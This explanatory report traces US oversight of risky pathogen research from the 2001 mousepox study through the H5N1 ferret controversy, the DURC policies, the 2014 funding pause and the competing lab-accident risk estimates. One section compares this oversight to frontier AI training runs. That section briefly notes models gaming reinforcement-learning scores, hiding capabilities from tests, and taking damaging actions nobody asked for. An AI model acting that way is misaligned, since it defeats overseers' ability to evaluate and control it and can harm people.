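# Reviewing risky experiments before their results are known: US policy on dual-use and enhanced-pathogen research, and its use as a model for AI training runs

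## What it means to review an experiment before its result exists

Biologists sometimes run experiments on viruses and bacteria that could produce a more dangerous organism than the one they started with. They can't be sure whether a particular experiment will do so until they run it. Since 2013 the US government has tried to judge the riskiest of these experiments in advance, when there is only a plan and a hypothesis. More recently, people working on AI policy have proposed a similar review for training the most capable AI models, whose abilities are also partly unknown until training is under way or finished.

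The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), the "2024 policy", replaced the 2017 Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the "2026 policy", replaced the 2024 policy. It bars all federal funding for one class of experiment.

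### Dual use, gain of function, pandemic potential

Research is dual use when people could use its results for good or harm. That describes a great deal of biology, so the rules single out a smaller group called dual use research of concern (DURC). This is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no change, to do serious harm. Serious harm includes damage to human health, crops, animals, the environment or national security.

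"Gain of function" covers more than dangerous research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) applies the term to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations arise in nature all the time. A virus strain that grows faster, making a vaccine easier to produce, has gained a function, and the 2024 policy lists making high-growth strains among the work that normally falls outside its strictest category. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) also warns that the term includes much research that is not high risk. The term became common in public argument after 2011, when two studies of H5N1 bird flu caused alarm, and many people now use it only for the dangerous research.

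A pathogen with pandemic potential (PPP) is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably in people and to make them moderately to severely ill. H5N1 can be deadly in people, but it does not spread easily between them. The Congressional Research Service gives an estimated fatality rate of about 60% for the human H5N1 cases that drew attention in the early 2000s, compared with one estimate of 1.1% for COVID-19 in the United States. Most of the people who caught H5N1 had been exposed to animals. An experiment that made H5N1 spread easily between people could create what the 2024 policy calls a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). A virus circulating in nature is never a PEPP, however deadly, because "enhanced" refers to changes made by an experiment.

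Defenders of the work argue that viruses mutate anyway, and that knowing which changes matter helps public health agencies watch for them and prepare vaccines. Some add that only this kind of experiment can prove that a wild virus is able to acquire pandemic potential. Critics reply that such research does not lead to vaccines or drugs, and that computer modeling and other safer methods could be as effective. Reviewers have difficulty weighing the benefit against the harm because both are about equally hypothetical.

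### Accident and misuse

The harm can come about in two ways, which call for different precautions. One is an accident, in which the organism escapes by infecting a worker or leaving the building in some other way. The precautions against this are called biosafety and consist mainly of containment. US laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, the highest of which is for dangerous agents that may have no vaccine or treatment.

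Misuse requires a person who means harm, and that person might steal the organism or read about it. Biosecurity, which means precautions against theft and misuse, therefore covers information as well as the organism itself. If a published study explains which changes make a virus more transmissible, a reader can try to apply the finding without access to the original laboratory, however good its containment is. Withholding the paper does not make the virus less likely to leak from the laboratory. A reviewer has to consider the organism and the information separately, and an experiment might be acceptable on one count but not the other.

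The data on accidents are poor, even though accidents ought to be the easier of the two to estimate. According to the Congressional Research Service, reporting requirements differ between institutions, some incidents are never reported outside the institution where they happened, and no single repository collects the rest. Some researchers conclude that a risk-benefit assessment is unlikely to settle whether an experiment is worth running, because data are missing, the events have not happened yet, and people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Others point out that people in other fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data.

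A committee can ask some useful questions about an experiment even if, as the sceptics seem right to say, it can't put a reliable number on the chance of a pandemic. It can ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same scientific question, or whether the laboratory has shown that it can respond quickly to an accident. The 2024 policy told reviewers to ask both.

### When an authority can step in

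The earliest opportunity for review comes when a scientist asks for money. The funding agency can judge only the proposal, which describes the organism, the planned experiments and the finding the scientist hopes for. If the agency says no, nothing dangerous has been made, although the scientist may look for money elsewhere.

An agency can also review an experiment after awarding the grant but before the work begins. Under the 2024 policy, work in the covered categories could not begin until the agency had approved a risk mitigation plan, a written set of safeguards and changes to the experiment. This also applied to new experiments under an existing grant, so a project could continue its other work while the covered experiment awaited approval.

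Once the work is under way, an authority depends on the researchers to tell it what is happening. It can ask for regular progress reports and impose a stopping rule, a condition set in advance that obliges researchers to halt and report if a certain result appears. The 2026 policy contains a strict stopping rule. If research may have crossed into the prohibited class, the lead scientist must halt at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Rules like this exist because an experiment could make a virus more virulent or more transmissible even if nobody intended it to.

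At publication, an agency can also set conditions on how a team communicates its findings, and a journal can review the manuscript beyond ordinary peer review. But by then the team already knows the results, and collaborators, the journal's reviewers and anyone who heard the work presented at a conference may know them too.

Finally, an authority can wait until a product exists and then decide whether its maker may sell it, as medicines regulators do in their best-known decisions. This suits drugs reasonably well, because most of the people a drug could hurt are patients who have not yet taken it, but a pathogen can infect a laboratory worker on the day it is created.

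The later a review happens, the more information the reviewer has. A reviewer who waits for the result doesn't have to guess, and doesn't hold up experiments that would have turned out harmless. But if the result is bad, the laboratory already has the organism and its staff know how they got it. The 2024 policy required institutions to have a way of accounting for such organisms and destroying them when no longer needed, but the staff would still know what they had learned. A stopping rule still helps because it limits what the team does next, though it can't undo the result that triggered it.

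The drawback of reviewing an experiment early is that the reviewer must act on a forecast. Somebody has to decide how likely a dangerous outcome must be before an experiment needs review. Under the 2024 policy, experts had to have "reasonably anticipated" the outcome.

### Who does the reviewing

The principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads the project, first decides whether the research might fall under the rules and, if so, sends it for review. The PI is a sensible choice because they know the experiment best, but they are also the person who most wants to run it, which makes this step a weak point.

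If the PI flags the work, it goes to the institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people at the PI's university or company. The committee assesses the risks and benefits and works with the PI on the mitigation plan. Members with a stake in the project must recuse themselves, but the committee still answers to an institution that wants the grant.

The funding agency provides the first outside check. It examines what the PI and the committee have concluded, can ask about projects they did not flag, and decides whether to fund the work. The largest such agency is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research and is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Under the 2024 policy, the riskiest proposals also went to a department-level panel, whose officials could not report directly to the head of the component that might fund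 the work. Some agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, have no department above them and had to fill both roles. The 2026 policy instead gives the outside review to a single federal panel.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issues and revises the government-wide policy but generally is not involved in individual cases. It may examine a sample of decisions to see whether agencies apply the rules consistently.

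The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) gives advice but cannot approve or block anything. Its NIH charter, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, provides for up to 25 voting members, with expertise ranging from virology to law enforcement and scientific publishing. The charter estimates an annual running cost of only $147,127, with staff support equal to a fifth of one person's time. It dates from April 2024 and was due to lapse after two years unless the government renewed it.

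### A condition on money, and a law

Most of these review policies are conditions of federal funding rather than ordinary law. An agency writes the policy into the terms of a grant, and a university agrees to follow it by accepting the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes such policies as lacking the force of law but mandatory in practice for those who want federal funds.

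The threat of losing federal funding gives the government strong leverage over research universities. Under the 2024 policy, an institution that committed a violation could lose funding for its other life-science research as well as for the project at fault. The 2026 policy allows agencies to bar a violator from federal life-science funding for up to five years. It also requires recipients to confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions, a term from the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. A false certification may therefore create separate legal liability, but only for recipients of federal funding.

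The policy has much less hold over privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must check all of its life-science research against the 2026 definitions and report any privately funded work that meets them, but the funding ban doesn't cover that work. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. This gap is sizeable. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. A footnote to the 2026 policy says that stopping all of the prohibited research by US entities would need additional legislation.

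The select agent regulations, by contrast, are binding law. They rest on 2002 statutes that require HHS and the Department of Agriculture to keep lists of organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Anyone who wants to hold a listed agent must register, regardless of who funds the work. The government checks the backgrounds of people who will have access, the facility must have safety, security and emergency plans, and violators face civil fines. In 2023 the program covered 8,599 people and 226 entities.

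The regulations even define "principal investigator" more narrowly than the funding policies, which allow several on a single grant. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, the term means "the one individual" whom an entity designates to direct a project.

The regulations start from a list of agents that officials already consider dangerous. They mostly control possession of those agents, though they also require federal review of certain restricted experiments. The funding policies can cover an experiment because of what it might produce, but they bind only those who accept federal money. A privately funded experiment on an unlisted organism can fall outside both.

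### Why a training run poses a similar problem

A frontier training run produces one of the most capable AI models in several stages. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network a huge amount of text and other data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This can take thousands of specialized chips weeks or months. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks such as writing software or solving math problems, an automated or human judge scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

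Evaluation means testing what the model can do, including capabilities its developer doesn't want it to have. Developers test intermediate versions as well as the final one. A company will often use a model internally, for instance to write code, before releasing it to customers. It can release the model through a service it controls or publish the weights for anyone to download.

Developers can use smaller training runs to estimate fairly well how far a model's average prediction error will fall as they add data and computing power. But average error is a poor guide to particular skills. Two models with nearly the same error may differ in whether they can find a software flaw or plan a laboratory procedure. Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty because a model can find ways of scoring well that the task's designers did not foresee. Testing after the run reduces the uncertainty but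 does not remove it, because a model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the right way to elicit it.

The distinction between accident and misuse also applies to AI training runs. A model that can operate a computer might take damaging actions that nobody asked for, including during training or internal use, before release. Someone with bad intentions might use the model to do harm, or steal it by copying the file that contains its finished weights. A review held just before release would come after some of these dangers had already arisen. Funding conditions are harder to apply to AI, because companies pay for most frontier training runs with private money, so conditions on federal research grants would give the government little control over them.

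## From censoring papers to screening proposals, 2001 to 2013

In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia published a study of mousepox, a mouse virus related to smallpox. They had been looking for a way to control the country's mouse plagues and ended up with a much deadlier virus. *Dual-use decision making* reports that it killed every mouse without immunity, every vaccinated mouse, and 60% of genetically resistant mice. The deaths among vaccinated mice caused particular concern because they suggested that someone could alter smallpox in the same way and defeat the vaccine.

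According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the researchers had pointed out when they sought approval that a lethal virus was possible. They thought it unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant to mousepox. A biosafety committee and an Australian government committee on genetic modification both reviewed the proposal, and Jackson said that neither raised any issue beyond routine containment. The advance review made no difference, apparently because nobody thought that an unlikely outcome called for anything more.

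The Australian government later concluded that publishing the study was safer than keeping it secret. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* attributes that decision largely to a worry that another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing what could happen.

### The Fink report and the first reviews of papers

Later in 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to US senators and media figures, infecting 22 people and killing five. US policymakers began to pay much more attention to the misuse of biology. *Dual dual-use research of concern* recounts that no national or international body had the authority to weigh the risks and benefits of worrying research when a scientist proposed it. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to study the problem. *A New Synthesis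 for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) credits the committee's 2004 report with introducing the term "dual use dilemma".

The Fink report listed seven "experiments of concern". These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe virulent
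- make a pathogen easier to transmit
- change the range of species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The mousepox study fits the first item. Each item describes something an experiment might produce, so a reviewer could apply the list to a proposal as well as to a finished paper.

In practice, the early reviews dealt with papers. The government created the NSABB in 2004, and the board's first case came the next year, when government scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that the board quickly supported publication without much public debate. The scientists had already reconstructed the virus, so the board could only advise on the paper.

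In 2007 the NSABB proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research more generally. Its definition of DURC already contained the phrase "reasonably anticipated" and covered knowledge as well as organisms and technologies. But successive administrations gave no official response for more than four years, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The proposal was still unanswered in late 2011, when the board received two papers on bird flu.

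### The H5N1 ferret experiments

Nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Some people thought it would have done so already if it could. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin tried to find out, both with NIH funding. They also wanted to know which genetic changes would let the virus spread this way, so that health agencies could look for them in wild viruses.

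Both groups worked with ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in influenza studies, and each produced modified H5N1 viruses that passed between the animals through the air. This answered the main question, at least for ferrets. It also meant that two laboratories now held the kind of virus that public health officials had hoped would never appear.

Fouchier announced his result at an influenza conference before publishing it. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the result "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press reported it with alarm.

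Researchers disagreed about how dangerous H5N1 was even before it was altered in the laboratory. Fouchier and colleagues counted 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virologist Peter Palese argued that this overstated how deadly the virus was, because the count left out people with mild infections or no symptoms. Michael Osterholm and Nicholas Kelley replied that the available blood surveys supported a fatality rate of 30% to 80%. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* sets out the dispute. A reviewer estimating the harm from an escaped virus would therefore have started from a very uncertain fatality rate, and would also have had to consider whether the laboratory changes had made the virus milder.

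Fouchier's group had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group had submitted its own to *Nature*. The NSABB reviewed both in the fall of 2011 and, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, voted unanimously against publishing either in full. The board worried mainly about misuse, and secondarily about accidents in other laboratories that might try to repeat the work.

On 20 December 2011, NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the board's advice public. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone replicate the experiments. HHS agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors as a non-binding recommendation. The government also said it was working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. *US government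 urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, called the request unprecedented.

### The moratorium and the reversal

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered research leading to H5N1 viruses that were more transmissible in mammals (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The researchers also agreed not to experiment during that time with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. They defended the work as safe and important, and said the pause would give others time to discuss it.

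The 60-day moratorium lasted a year. Forty researchers signed a statement ending it in January 2013, but projects funded by the US government stayed on hold because the government had not finished its rules.

Meanwhile, the advice to withhold details was losing support. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, where the authors presented additional unpublished data and clarified what their viruses could do. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a letter from the meeting, in which 22 scientists and public health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the NSABB to review revised versions of both papers.

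The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12–6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The majority wanted several scientific clarifications to Fouchier's paper first, and said it should not include any additional information that would help someone make a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne in mammals. Despite these conditions, some accounts treat both votes as support for full publication.

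The majority had concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus with both of those properties. It also gave more weight to the benefits than the board had in the fall. New evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild suggested that knowing the mutations could help with surveillance and choosing vaccines. And the majority feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information.

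The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's modified viruses appeared to be as pathogenic as the original strain, and that his paper would help someone misuse them in the near term. They were less worried about Kawaoka's work because it involved less virulent strains. They also doubted that the data would be much use to health agencies soon, because viruses in nature might evolve differently and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain quickly enough to stop it spreading.

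This disagreement was partly about values and partly about a factual question, how sick the modified virus made animals. The reviewers disagreed about the facts even though the experiments were over and they could read the manuscript and question the authors.

NIH director Francis Collins endorsed the board's new advice on 20 April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. Fouchier's took longer because the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop him from submitting the revised version, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported. *Science* published his paper in June.

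### Why reviewing the manuscript came too late

People who wanted tighter control had reason to be unhappy with the outcome. The NSABB could only advise, and the journals eventually published both papers. Even if the journals had withheld the details permanently, two laboratories would still have had the viruses.

The researchers complained that the government had objected only after their experiments succeeded. NIH had funded the work, and the NSABB itself found that both groups had worked under rigorous biosafety conditions, with inspections under the select agent regulations. After the government objected, their field stopped work for a year while officials decided what rules should apply.

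Public health agencies also stood to lose from redaction. The details would be most useful in countries where H5N1 was circulating, so a redacted paper needed a system for deciding who abroad could see the rest, but the promised system was never set up. NSABB member Ken Berns said that officials "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency was willing to take on the job. This suggests that the board reversed itself partly because it had no workable alternative. The board's own document gives more prominence to the scientific reasons, but it also describes controlled access as a critical, unmet need.

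The board also said that scientists and officials should identify dual-use problems early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready. It had held that view before the H5N1 case, but by 2012 the government had just been through the embarrassment of dealing with such problems late.

### The 2012 policy on dual-use research

The government released its first general DURC policy on 29 March 2012, while the NSABB was still meeting. The policy revived the board's 2007 proposal and required federal agencies to review the unclassified life-science research they funded or were considering funding.

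An agency began with two checks. It asked whether the project involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins, which included anthrax, Ebola virus, the smallpox viruses, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and highly pathogenic bird flu. It then asked whether researchers could reasonably anticipate that the project would have any of seven effects:

- make an agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupt immunity or make a vaccine less effective, without a clinical or agricultural justification
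- make an agent resist useful treatments or evade detection
- make an agent more stable, easier to transmit or easier to disperse
- change which hosts or tissues an agent can infect
- make a host population more susceptible
- recreate an eradicated or extinct agent

Most of these come from the Fink report in some form. If a project met both conditions, the agency decided whether it met the full definition of DURC. If it did, the agency weighed the risks and benefits and reviewed a plan to reduce the risks. It could decline to fund good science if no plan was adequate.

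Epstein points out that this policy would have caught the two H5N1 projects at the proposal stage. But it would have missed a study like the Australian mousepox work, because mousepox virus was not on the list of 15. A short list lets scientists tell at once whether a rule might apply to them, but it can miss an experiment that is alarming because of what scientists could learn from it about other viruses, even if the virus being studied is no danger to people.

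Epstein also criticizes the policy for setting no higher standard for research that could start a pandemic than for research with much smaller possible consequences. Agencies used the same risk assessment and the same kind of plan for both.

The 2012 policy gave duties to funding agencies, and a companion policy added duties for the universities and other institutions receiving the money. The White House published the companion policy in draft in February 2013 and in final form on 24 September 2014. It kept the same 15 agents and seven effects, and it required institutions to identify research covered by the policy and work with the agencies on plans to mitigate the risks. Officials argued that the laboratories were in the best position to design the safeguards. The policy also formalized the system's reliance on scientists and their employers to flag their own work.

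### The 2013 framework for H5N1 proposals

HHS meanwhile prepared a stricter procedure for H5N1 alone. The draft appears in *A Path Forward*, a set of NIH slides from November 2012. It covered research that could reasonably be expected to make H5N1 more transmissible or pathogenic, or to widen the range of species it infects. It exempted studies that only described naturally occurring strains, so that health agencies could keep examining new samples quickly.

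Influenza researchers discussed the draft at an international workshop that December, and many thought it covered too much. Government Executive (2013) reported that Kawaoka suggested limiting it to research meant to make the virus spread better through the air. Thomas Inglesby, who ran a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, liked the proposed criteria but argued that the moratorium should continue until experts agreed on what the risks were (CIDRAP, *H5N1 researchers question proposed HHS funding framework*).

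HHS narrowed the scope much as Kawaoka had suggested. The final framework, released on 21 February 2013, applied to proposals that could reasonably be expected to produce H5N1 viruses "transmissible among mammals by respiratory droplets". The draft would also have sent a proposal to the department if researchers expected the virus to defeat an available vaccine. In the final version, that outcome alone was not enough, although the 2012 DURC policy still applied to it. The government's strictest procedure therefore covered the result that had caused the latest scandal, but not the kind that had caused concern in 2001.

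A proposal within the scope had to meet all seven of these criteria before HHS could fund it:

1. The virus could arise through a natural evolutionary process.
2. The research addresses a scientific question of high significance to public health.
3. No feasible alternative would answer the same question with less risk.
4. The researchers can sufficiently manage the biosafety risks to laboratory workers and the public.
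5. The researchers can sufficiently manage the biosecurity risks.
6. The researchers expect to share the information broadly, so that it can benefit global health.
7. The type of funding allows appropriate oversight of how the researchers conduct and communicate the work.

Criteria 1 and 6 (natural plausibility and open sharing) concern the expected result. Criterion 2 (public health significance) concerns the research question, and criterion 3 (safer alternatives) concerns the choice of experiment. Criteria 4 and 5 (biosafety and biosecurity) concern the laboratory, and the last criterion concerns the government's ability to intervene.

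Reviewers can check much of what they need to know about a laboratory before the work starts. The NIH slides mention staff training, containment barriers, locks, occupational health programs and regular reviews by a biosafety committee. But reviewers also have to predict what the experiment will produce, because a laboratory suited to the original virus may be poorly suited to the altered one. The NSABB had noted in March 2012 that biosafety requirements might be different if the engineered viruses had greatly altered properties.

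Epstein considers the criterion on natural evolution the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Creating a virus that would almost certainly never arise in nature exposes people to a risk they would not otherwise face, and studying it offers little protection against real outbreaks. The draft had required evidence that the virus could emerge in the foreseeable future. The final wording required only that natural evolution could produce it, which is a much easier test to pass.

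The criterion is also hard to apply in advance. Before the ferret studies, scientists didn't know whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which was what Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to find out. A reviewer would have had to assume that it could, unless there was already good evidence, in which case there would have been less reason to fund the experiment.

None of the seven criteria required the benefits to exceed the risks, though the accompanying text made comparing the two part of the risk assessment.

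Under this procedure, the funding agency reviewed a proposal first and then sent it to a department-level group, which could add expertise in areas such as security, law and emergency preparedness. The second review was supposed to reduce the conflict of interest that arises when an agency judges research it wants to fund. The agency needed the department's approval to fund the work, but could still decline after receiving it.

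Amy Patterson, the NIH official who presented the framework, expected the extra review to add three or four weeks. She also said that the Fouchier and Kawaoka studies would probably have passed it, according to CIDRAP's *Feds unveil new policies for 'dual-use' H5N1 research* (2013), so the new rules would probably not have prevented the experiments that led to them. But they would have required a discussion of the risks, and of how to publish the results, before anyone had a dangerous virus or a manuscript. That is an improvement on what happened in 2011, though the strongest critics of the experiments probably had a different change in mind.

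NIH acknowledged in its slides that "unanticipated results will likely occur", and suggested that agencies could require periodic reassessments as a condition of some grants. The criterion on funding mechanisms existed partly so that an agency could impose new safeguards if a project took an unexpected turn. Patterson said that scientists would still find gray areas when deciding whether the framework applied to them, and that she didn't think officials could remove the need for judgment.

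In August 2013 HHS extended the framework to certain experiments with H7N9, another bird flu, which had begun killing people in China earlier that year. The framework still covered only two types of influenza, and the 15 agents in the DURC policy included no coronavirus. An experiment expected to make a coronavirus more transmissible could therefore go ahead without either review until October 2014, when the government paused funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS.

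## The funding pause and the making of the P3CO framework, 2014 to 2017

In the summer of 2014, US officials disclosed three accidents at federal laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had moved anthrax bacteria out of high containment, mistakenly believing the bacteria were dead. Another CDC laboratory had sent out a sample of a milder bird flu virus without realizing that it was contaminated with H5N1. On the NIH campus, workers found old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH later commissioned, lists accidents with these three pathogens among the events that led to the funding pause.

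Nobody caught a disease from these accidents, but they damaged confidence in the best laboratories. Under the 2013 framework for H5N1, reviewers had judged whether researchers could manage the biosafety risks largely by looking at the building, the equipment and the training. In the two CDC cases, the containment equipment had not failed, but people had carried the material past it because they were wrong about what they were carrying.

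Critics of the H5N1 work were already organizing. In May, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics written after the Nazi medical trials. On their reading, scientists may run an experiment that endangers human life only if its humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risk and no safer method could deliver them. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group, whose scientists and public health experts included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, issued a joint statement. Its central claim, quoted in ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen*, was that accident risks with newly created pandemic pathogens "raise grave new concerns". The group wanted researchers to curtail such experiments until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of their risks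 and benefits.

### What the pause stopped

Three months later, on 17 October 2014, the government largely did as the group had asked. It stopped new funding for research that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more pathogenic, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Researchers could still study naturally occurring strains, unless they expected the tests to enhance the virus. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security.

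The government planned to spend six months collecting advice from the NSABB and the National Academies and another three months writing a policy, but the pause lasted more than three years.

In answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that agencies had stopped affected work funded through contracts, while scientists with existing grants were to pause voluntarily. The pause covered every influenza virus, including mild ones, but excluded computer modeling and experiments on isolated genes that could not produce an infectious virus. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) told applicants they could still submit proposals for affected work. Peer reviewers would note any affected experiments without lowering the score, and NIH staff might then steer the project toward work that the pause didn't cover.

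NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and, according to the Congressional Research Service, sent letters about them to 14 institutions. By the end of the pause, the number usually cited was 21. Officials eventually exempted 10 of these, five on influenza and five on MERS, according to The Blaze (2017), citing the *New York Times*. NIH director Francis Collins called the other 11 "probably obsolete" by the time funding resumed, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

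NIH granted most of the exemptions quickly. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reported that NIH had released seven studies after two months, including all five on MERS. The MERS scientists had been trying to develop a small animal that could stand in for human patients. The virologist Kanta Subbarao said in GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) that the pause had affected this work. A virus adapted to make mice sick is more pathogenic in a mammal, so it met the government's definition even though nobody intended to make it more contagious in people. Thomas Inglesby, who supported the pause, agreed that ending it for the coronavirus work was "reasonable and prudent", according to NPR's *NIH Allows Restart of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014).

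The flu researchers had a stronger complaint. Yoshihiro Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that he already had government approval for further H5N1 transmission studies, which he now had to stop. Although he had waited out the year-long voluntary moratorium and the government had issued new rules, he did not know "what else is needed". One thing still missing was agreement on how large the risk was.

### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

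In December 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, offered a calculation. They presented it as an illustration of what a fuller assessment could do, and confined it to work on a virulent influenza virus that spreads between people. It multiplies the chance of an accident by the number of people who would die:

*expected deaths per year = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide × number of deaths in the resulting pandemic*

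**Chance of an infection.** US laboratories working with select agents reported four infections at biosafety level 3 between 2004 and 2010, over a combined 2,044 laboratory-years. The resulting rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year was treated as a minimum, because the 2,044 included laboratories at other biosafety levels. In the level 3 laboratories of NIH's own infectious disease institute, three workers caught infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

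In one simulation, a virus that infected a laboratory worker had a 10% to 20% chance of escaping control. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a wider range of 5% to 60%, which came from simpler models. Multiplying this range by the laboratory infection rates gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

**Number of deaths.** Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was about 7 billion at the time of the estimate. The authors assumed that 1% of infected people would die if the virus were greatly weakened, and 60% in the worst case, close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1. They estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, since 1% of 24% of 7 billion is about 17 million.

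The result was an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The lower figure matches a low toll of about 17 million, so the slip doesn't affect it. The estimate from the NIH records was between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

An expected toll of 2,000 deaths is an average over many hypothetical years, nearly all with no deaths and a very few with millions.

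Lipsitch and Inglesby said their figures could be too high or too low. Flu transmission studies usually took place in laboratories with better containment than ordinary biosafety level 3, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people, so the real risk could be lower. But the work could also move to countries with looser standards, and the calculation left out theft and deliberate misuse.

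### Fouchier's reply

In January 2015, Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had done one of the two H5N1 studies, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that averages across many laboratories ignored the precautions in his own. When he removed the infections that did not involve viruses from the same select agent records, none were left. He therefore estimated fewer than one viral infection in some 70,000 person-years of access to these agents, or less than 0.0014% per person-year.

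He then reduced this figure for each precaution. His staff handled the viruses inside airtight cabinets and worked with animals in pairs, which he assumed made an infection at least 10 times less likely. The staff were vaccinated against H5N1, and he took the vaccine to be 65% effective. They would also receive an antiviral drug after any possible exposure, which he took to be 80% effective. For a laboratory with 10 workers, he calculated less than one infection in a million years.

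Fouchier lowered his estimate further to account for the chance of spread. He reasoned that a vaccinated and treated worker would shed perhaps 100 times less virus, that quarantine would cut the number of people exposed by a factor of 100, and that the virus would be at most half as transmissible as a pandemic strain. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years".

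The table compares his inputs with those in the version of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate that also counts worker-years. The last column shows the factor by which each of his choices lowers the result.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic infection rate per worker-year | about 1% | under 0.0014% | about 700 |
| Better containment and training | no reduction | divided by 10 | 10 |
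| Vaccination | no reduction | 65% effective | about 3 |
| Antiviral treatment | no reduction | 80% effective | 5 |
| Chance of spread, before precautions | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | 1 |
| Infected worker gives off less virus | no reduction | divided by 100 | 100 |
| Quarantine | no reduction | divided by 100 | 100 |
| Less transmissible virus | no reduction | divided by 2 | 2 |
| Chance of escape and spread per worker-year | 0.05% to 0.6% | 0.000000000025% to 0.0000000003% | about 2 billion |

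Fouchier also thought that Lipsitch and Inglesby had greatly overestimated how many people would catch the virus and die, but he gave no replacement figures. Even with their worst case of 1.4 billion deaths, his highest probability gives an expected toll of about 0.004 deaths per worker-year, compared with the millions they estimated. The estimates differed so widely because the two sides disagreed about the accident rate and the precautions.

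### Which inputs hold up

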